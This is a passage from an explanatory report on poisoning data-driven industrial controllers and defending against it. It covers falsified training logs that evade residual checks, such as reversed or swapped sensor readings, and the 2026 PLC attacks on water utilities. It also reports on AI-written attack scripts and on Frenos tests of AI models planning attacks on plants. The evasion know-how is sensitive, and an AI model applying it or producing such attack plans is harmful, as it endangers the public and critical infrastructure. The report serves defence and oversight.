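$$C_2' = C_2 + \alpha C_1, \qquad a_2(k) = -\alpha y_1(k),$$

where $a_2$ is what the attacker adds to sensor 2's records. In the tank, $\alpha$ is 1.

An engineer who knows what the sensors measure can distinguish the two cases. If the data sheet for sensor 2 specifies that it reports one and a half times the level, the log is false. The earlier result that five level sensors can correct two false readings also relies on this knowledge. Without it, the engineer can't be certain whether the log is false, even with more sensors or when the attacker is known to have changed only one sensor's records.

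Shinohara and colleagues also conclude that unprotected records cannot improve a controller's worst-case guarantee, because an attack could have produced any values they contain. They add that records cannot guarantee that a quantity will stay within its limits unless that quantity's own records are protected. Operators should therefore protect the records of every measurement that has a hard safety limit.

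### Recovering the false records

Their remedy builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which uses recorded stretches of operation in place of a model. At each step, a program looks for weights $g$ that combine these stretches as follows:

$$\begin{bmatrix} U_p \\ Y_p \\ U_f \\ Y_f \end{bmatrix} g = \begin{bmatrix} u_p \\ y_p \\ u_f \\ y_f \end{bmatrix}.$$

Capital letters stand for the commands and readings in the log, and small letters for those of the running plant. The index $p$ marks the first part of each stretch, which must match the plant's recent past, and $f$ marks the rest, which predicts the future. The program chooses the combination with the best predicted outcome among those that match the past, then carries out its first commands. False records in the log make these predictions wrong.

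Secure DeePC, the version that Shinohara and colleagues propose, starts with the protected records only. It adds a small random signal to the commands so that the new data are varied enough to learn from. From the live readings, it then learns a matrix $F$ that predicts the unprotected sensors from recent commands and protected readings:

$$y_{\text{unprotected}}(k) = F\,\zeta(k),$$

where $\zeta(k)$ contains those recent commands and readings. The program applies $F$ to the old protected records to calculate what the unprotected ones should have been, and then controls the plant with the repaired log.

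In the example, if the live sensors now read 640 and 960, the program can calculate that sensor 2 reports 1.5 times the level, so its first record should have been 900 instead of 300. This does not contradict the proof, because the live readings add information that is not in the log. The actual method applies the same idea to earlier commands and readings.

The researchers simulated a cart that balances a pole. The records of the cart's position and the pole's angle were protected, and the attacker subtracted the position from the speed records. Standard DeePC, using the poisoned log, lost control in all 20 trials. A version that used only the protected records followed its targets well but exceeded the speed limit. Secure DeePC exceeded the limit slightly at first, then repaired the log and stayed within every limit. In this simulation, 39 steps of random signals, or about four seconds,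 make the commands varied enough. The same number of steps would take almost four hours in a plant that acts every six minutes.

The method assumes that the live readings are clean. If an attacker also falsifies them, the program may learn a false $F$ and use it to repair the log incorrectly. The protected sensors must also be enough to determine the plant's state, and exact recovery requires noise-free readings. Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy data and simultaneous attacks on records and live readings for future work.

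### Changes that partial knowledge cannot expose

Between complete knowledge of a plant and none at all, an engineer may know some facts about it, such as the range of a factor. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, worked out which falsifications a residual check with such partial knowledge must miss. Their engineer knows only that $A$ belongs to a set $\mathcal{A}$ and $B$ to a set $\mathcal{B}$. The check tries all the allowed models and keeps the smallest total residual:

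$$S = \inf_{A_c \in \mathcal{A},\, B_c \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_k r_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r_k, \qquad r_k = x_{k+1} - A_cx_k - B_cu_k.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the normal size of random disturbances. If $S$ exceeds a threshold, the engineer rejects the log.

The attacker changes the sensor readings while the engineer is collecting data, and stops before the finished controller runs. Each false reading is the true one multiplied by a matrix, plus an offset, and both can change over time. The main theorem assumes that the engineer knows nothing about $B$. It then identifies all such changes that leave $S$ the same for every possible log. They have no offset and use the same matrix $T$ at every step, and $T$ must satisfy two conditions:

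$$T^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}T = \Sigma^{-1}, \qquad A \in \mathcal{A} \iff TAT^{-1} \in \mathcal{A}.$$

The first condition keeps the residuals the same size. If the disturbances are equally large in all directions, this condition allows only rotations and reflections. The second condition keeps the false plant among those the engineer considers possible. The false log then seems to come from a plant with $TAT^{-1}$ and $TB$ in place of $A$ and $B$.

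The simplest example reverses the sign of every reading, so $T = -I$. For the tank, readings are deviations from the target, so a level 50 millimetres too high is recorded as 50 millimetres too low. $A$ stays the same but $B$ becomes $-B$, so opening the valve seems to lower the level. With true records, an engineer could choose a gain of −0.4 to reduce the tank's factor from 0.9 to 0.5. With the reversed records, the engineer chooses +0.4, so the controller adds water when the tank is too full and the real factor becomes 1.3.

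An engineer who knows that opening the valve raises the level can expose the attack by excluding every model in which opening it lowers the level. None of the remaining models fits the reversed log well. The theorem's assumptions do not cover an engineer who knows this about $B$, so it does not guarantee that the attack will go undetected.

The attacker could also swap the readings of two identical tanks, so that each valve seems to fill the other tank. With the same gain of −0.4, the resulting controller would adjust the wrong valve in response to each level. If one tank were too full and the other too empty, the difference between their levels would grow by 30 percent at each step. Checking the data against which pipe leads to which tank would expose the swap.

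The theorem also assumes that the engineer is uncertain about how every state would change without commands. This assumption fails for the original tank without the open outlet, because the engineer knows that the water stays where it is. A constant offset can therefore still pass the mass balance check there, as the first section showed, even though the theorem excludes offsets.

Tsuboi and colleagues tested their attack on a simulated suspension system with four state variables. The system is unstable if its spectral radius, the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue, exceeds one. With a controller designed from unaltered data, the spectral radius was 0.924.

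| Change to the records | Size of the change | Score $S$ | Spectral radius with the resulting controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.36 | 60,200 | 0.948 |
| Earlier attack method | 21.35 | 22,100 | 1.234 |
| Attack that preserves the score | 23.17 | practically 0 | 2.674 |

The new attack did the most harm without raising the score. But the test favoured the attacker, who knew the true plant, the design method and the check. The records had no noise, and the engineer knew nothing about $A$ or $B$. The false records in the attack by Digge and colleagues fit the plant $A + \delta I$ exactly, so they would also score zero with such an engineer if they formed a continuous log.

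The attack also requires large changes to the readings. When the researchers limited the size of the changes to 15.55, the spectral radius fell to 1.657. At a limit of 8.99, it was 0.990 and the system remained stable. Checking how far readings normally vary might therefore help, although reversed readings would look normal for a tank that is above its target as often as below it.

In the researchers' scenario, the attacker stops reversing the tank's level readings before the controller goes into operation. If the attacker kept reversing the live readings, this would cancel the reversal in the training data, and the controller would run the tank properly until the attacker stopped. An operator could discover the reversal before then by briefly opening the valve and comparing the displayed level with a gauge on the tank itself.

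## Attacks on working plants and the advice given to operators

Researchers have poisoned learned controllers in simulations and on small robots. Attackers who targeted working plants in 2026 used simpler methods. They found industrial controllers that operators had left open to the internet, then changed the controllers' programs, their settings or the values on the operators' screens. Plant staff now have to prepare for both kinds of attack, often with little money.

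### Attacks on controllers in 2026

The most detailed official account is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI and six other US agencies published in April and updated in July. They blame an Iran-linked group for disrupting PLCs in water, energy and local government since at least March. The attackers connected to poorly secured PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software, copied the control programs, and changed or deleted parts of them.

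At one site, the attackers kept the instructions that the rest of the process needed but added new ones that overrode those keeping the process within safe limits. They also disabled alarms and shutdown logic, so a plant could become unsafe without any warning to its staff. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. In an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, attackers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their control programs.

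A larger wave of attacks hit water utilities in July 2026, when CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. More than 30 of them were in Minnesota, where the attacks came on 26 and 27 July. *Coordinated Attack on Rockwell MicroLogix PLCs Disrupts Water Systems Across 7 States*, the security company Avertium's summary of an FBI and EPA notice, reports that the attackers changed the PLCs' passwords and network addresses. Operators lost control of equipment, water pressure fell and some facilities flooded. Several towns told residents to boil their water. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes groups linked to Iran as the suspects, but TechRadar calls the attribution uncertain.

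The attack shut down the water plant in the small town of Braham. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, credit the water tower with saving the town's supply. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* adds that staff noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system, restored its software from a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds two days of drinking water, enough to cover an outage about thirty times as long.

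In Plymouth, a larger city, the attackers reached PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. The PLCs track water level, pressure, pump operation and alarms. Staff disconnected them from the cellular network and ran the equipment by hand. The city's public works director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the water supply was not affected.

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a newspaper report that hackers backed by Iran caused a four-day shutdown at a power plant in Britain. Neither the type of plant nor the affected devices are public, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attackers falsified any readings. On 23 November, 700WLW's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026) reported a new FBI warning about attacks on PLCs in water systems.

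### Altered programs and false displays

The FBI and its partners confirm that attackers falsified data on operators' screens, but they do not describe any forged sensor signals. A false number on a screen does not affect a learned controller that reads the sensors directly, but one that takes its data from the same supervisory system as the screen could be misled if the attacker has changed the data there. Stuxnet, which replayed recorded readings, is still a better documented example of falsified process data.

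Neither the FBI advisory on the 2026 attacks nor a second advisory that US agencies published in August mentions learned controllers, poisoned training data or backdoors.

This is weak evidence that no such controller exists. Investigators who compare a PLC's program with an old copy would not find a backdoor in a neural network's weights, and a dormant backdoor causes no incident for them to investigate. But attackers have little reason to go to the trouble of planting one while they can change a PLC's program over the internet.

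A residual check would have missed some of what they did. Suppose an attacker deletes the instruction that closes the example tank's valve at 800 millimetres. The level sensor still works, and the volume rises by 0.7 cubic metres per hour, which equals inflow minus outflow, so the mass-balance residual stays at zero until the tank overflows. The table compares this check with a float switch that cuts power to the inlet valve.

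| Attacker's change | Mass balance calculated from true sensor readings | Hard-wired float switch |
|---|---|---|
| Removes safe limits from the program | no alarm | stops the inflow |
| Falsifies the operator's screen | no alarm, unless the monitor also checks the displayed values | stops the inflow if the tank gets too full |
| Locks operators out of the PLC | no readings, if they pass through that PLC | stops the inflow if the tank gets too full |

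The FBI and its partners mainly recommend ordinary security measures. Operators should disconnect PLCs from the public internet, keep backups offline and compare each running program with a known good copy. If a PLC has a physical mode switch, operators should leave it in the position that blocks remote changes. Staff at the plant attacked with Triton had not done this. Operators should check the program before turning the switch, or they may lock in a malicious version.

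Operators could also compare a learned controller's weights with a stored copy. This would reveal a change made after installation, but not poisoning during training, because the stored copy would contain the same backdoor.

### AI-written scripts and tests of AI models

In the NSA's August advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies warn that attackers are using AI to write scripts against this widely used controller family and disguising them as monitoring tools. The most frequent targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

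The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory, including its program. The agencies believe the attackers are studying plants and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption, but report no physical damage from the scripts. An intruder who can write to a PLC's memory might also replace the readings stored there, with much the same effect as sensor spoofing, but the agencies describe no such case.

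The list of targeted models includes safety controllers, so a backup that runs on one of them may be exposed too.

The NSA and its partners say that AI dramatically reduces the time and skill needed to develop such tools. Security experts told Sabin that AI mainly helps attackers understand specialised equipment, whereas before they might have had to buy the device or study its manuals. The experts said AI had not fundamentally changed how attackers break in.

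The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, describes the results, which Frenos released in October without naming the models. Each model received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given goal. In 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan, success rates varied widely:

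| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three most successful models | about 90% |
| Three models that Frenos classed as frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Best US model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

Frenos used a fairly simple program to guide the models, and one of its founders said a better program could have improved the models' results. On the other hand, the tests scored plans, which can fail against real equipment.

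Some of the reassuring results on stealthy attacks assume that an attacker would find it hard to learn the system's model, as Liu and colleagues judged in 2009 for power grids. These developments weaken that assumption. The attackers in the FBI's account copied control programs from PLCs, and such programs can contain alarm limits and control rules. An AI model could help an attacker interpret them, but the Frenos results do not show whether it could also calculate false readings that pass a residual check.

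### The advice of nine agencies

CISA and its eight partner agencies published guidance on AI in industrial plants in December 2025, before these attacks. They advise operators to define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, and to record the inputs and outputs of every AI component. They also recommend that safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state trigger human intervention if AI updates the plant's control logic.

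Operators should also decide in advance when to return to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output no longer meets a safety or performance threshold. They need a failsafe that restores conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

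Having a person approve every command would be impractical in some existing systems. The learned policy at the Darmstadt factory chose new settings every three minutes, so someone would have to approve 480 sets of settings a day. A person could instead approve changes to the policy and its limits, and decide whether it may resume after a takeover.

The guidance covers some of the defences in the earlier sections but leaves out most of those that depend on a physical model.

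| Defence | Recommended by the nine agencies? |
|---|---|
| Limits on safe operation | yes |
| Comparison with alternative sensors | yes |
| Return to conventional or manual control | yes |
| Control over who can change training data | yes |
| Detection of unusual AI behaviour | yes |
| Residuals calculated from a physical model | no |
| Screening of training records with a physical model | no |
| Takeover limits based on what the backup can still recover from | no |
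| A protected measurement for the backup | no |

An operator could follow all the advice and still switch to conventional control too late. A rule that makes the switch when the tank reaches 800 millimetres counts as a threshold for safe behaviour, but the tank may already be outside the recoverable set by then.

The agencies also advise operators to keep updating AI models with new plant data, which reduces errors as equipment ages. But each update gives attackers an opportunity for the slow poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues demonstrated. The agencies tell operators to protect their training data and to include data poisoning in their threat models. Checking new records against a physical model before each update would add some protection.

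They also suggest that mature operators can move from fixed limits towards anomaly detection. An attacker can evade or poison such a detector, so it is safer to keep the fixed limits and add the detector to them.

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without allowing permanent access back in, so that AI systems don't become a route into the plant. This suits a program that predicts maintenance needs. But a learned controller outside the plant network needs a return path for its commands, and the plant must check whatever arrives on it.

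### Rules and standards

All of this guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state that it leaves existing legal obligations unchanged. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at US water utilities, but Sabin reports that it withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. Jones found growing support for stricter oversight and more funding after the attacks in July.

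The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and addresses some of the same threats. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components include those whose failure would endanger people or property, so the Act could cover a learned controller that can overfill a chemical tank, but it may not cover a program that only suggests economical set points.

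Providers of high-risk systems must take appropriate measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The law mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it does not require a backup controller or a physical model. These duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

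Technical standards offer limited help. In December 2025, CISA and its partners said that international AI standards mostly suit office computer systems rather than industrial plants. They pointed operators to three documents on AI security from the European standards body ETSI, and warned that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that apply to critical infrastructure. Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 call for designers to show that a safety function will fail only very rarely, which is much easier for a float switch than for a neural network. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety in 2024, but technical reports set no requirements.

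### False alarms and rare attacks

CISA and its partners also advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of true ones, which means how often real events occur. This comparison is discouraging for attack detectors. A detector that checks once an hour and has a 1 percent false alarm rate will produce

$$8{,}760 \times 0.01 \approx 88$$

false alarms a year, or 876 in a decade. Suppose the plant suffers one attack in that decade and the detector has a 90 percent chance of raising an alarm. The share of alarms that come from an attack is then

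$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 876} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Staff would investigate about a thousand alarms for each attack they found. One attack per decade may be too high an estimate for a typical utility. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so if attackers targeted 100 of them every month, as they did in July 2026, each would be attacked about once every 42 years on average.

If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, staff spend 44 hours a year on investigations. Staff who have answered hundreds of alarms without finding an attack will probably start to dismiss them. If every alarm automatically switches the plant to the backup for four hours, the plant runs on the backup for about 350 hours a year, or 4 percent of the time, and loses the learned controller's savings for those hours. Managers may then disconnect the automatic response.

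Operators could also raise the threshold. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a threshold one and a half times as high reduces false alarms from 88 a year to about one, but an attacker who stays just below it can falsify readings one and a half times as fast. Raising the tank's single-residual threshold from 0.35 to 0.525 cubic metres per hour would cut the time an attacker needs to create a 300-millimetre error from 77 minutes to 51. That may be a reasonable trade-off in a plant with independent trips. But real residuals often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the threshold may have to rise further to reduce false alarms that much.

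A detector is easier to justify if it also finds equipment faults. If it correctly reports ten failing sensors, valves or pumps a year, about one alarm in ten is useful, and staff have a reason to keep responding. But they may mistake an attack for another faulty sensor and simply recalibrate the sensor.

Adding a second check changes the figures much more. The table assumes that each check has a 1 percent hourly false alarm rate and a 90 percent chance of detecting the attack, and that the checks' errors are independent.

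| Condition for an alarm | False alarms per year | Chance of detecting the attack | Share of alarms caused by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 88 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Either of two checks | 174 | 99% | 0.06% |
| Both of two checks in the same hour | 0.9 | 81% | 8% |
| Any two of three checks in the same hour | 2.6 | 97% | 4% |
| All three checks in the same hour | 0.009 | 73% | 89% |

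Requiring two checks to agree cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 but misses more attacks. The two-out-of-three rule, which also suits the tank's float switches, detects more attacks than a single check and causes only two or three false alarms a year. Most of its alarms are still false, so they are better grounds for inspecting the plant than for shutting it down.

These figures depend heavily on the checks' errors being independent. Two checks that use the same level sensor will both fail when the sensor does, and maintenance on a pump can disturb a mass balance and a learned detector in the same hour. If a tenth of the first check's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, both will raise a false alarm together about nine times a year instead of once.

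The table's 90 percent chance of detection does not apply to stealthy attacks, so the second check should use a protected measurement, such as a gauge on the tank that a person reads after every alarm. At ten minutes per visit, checking 88 alarms a year would take about 15 hours.
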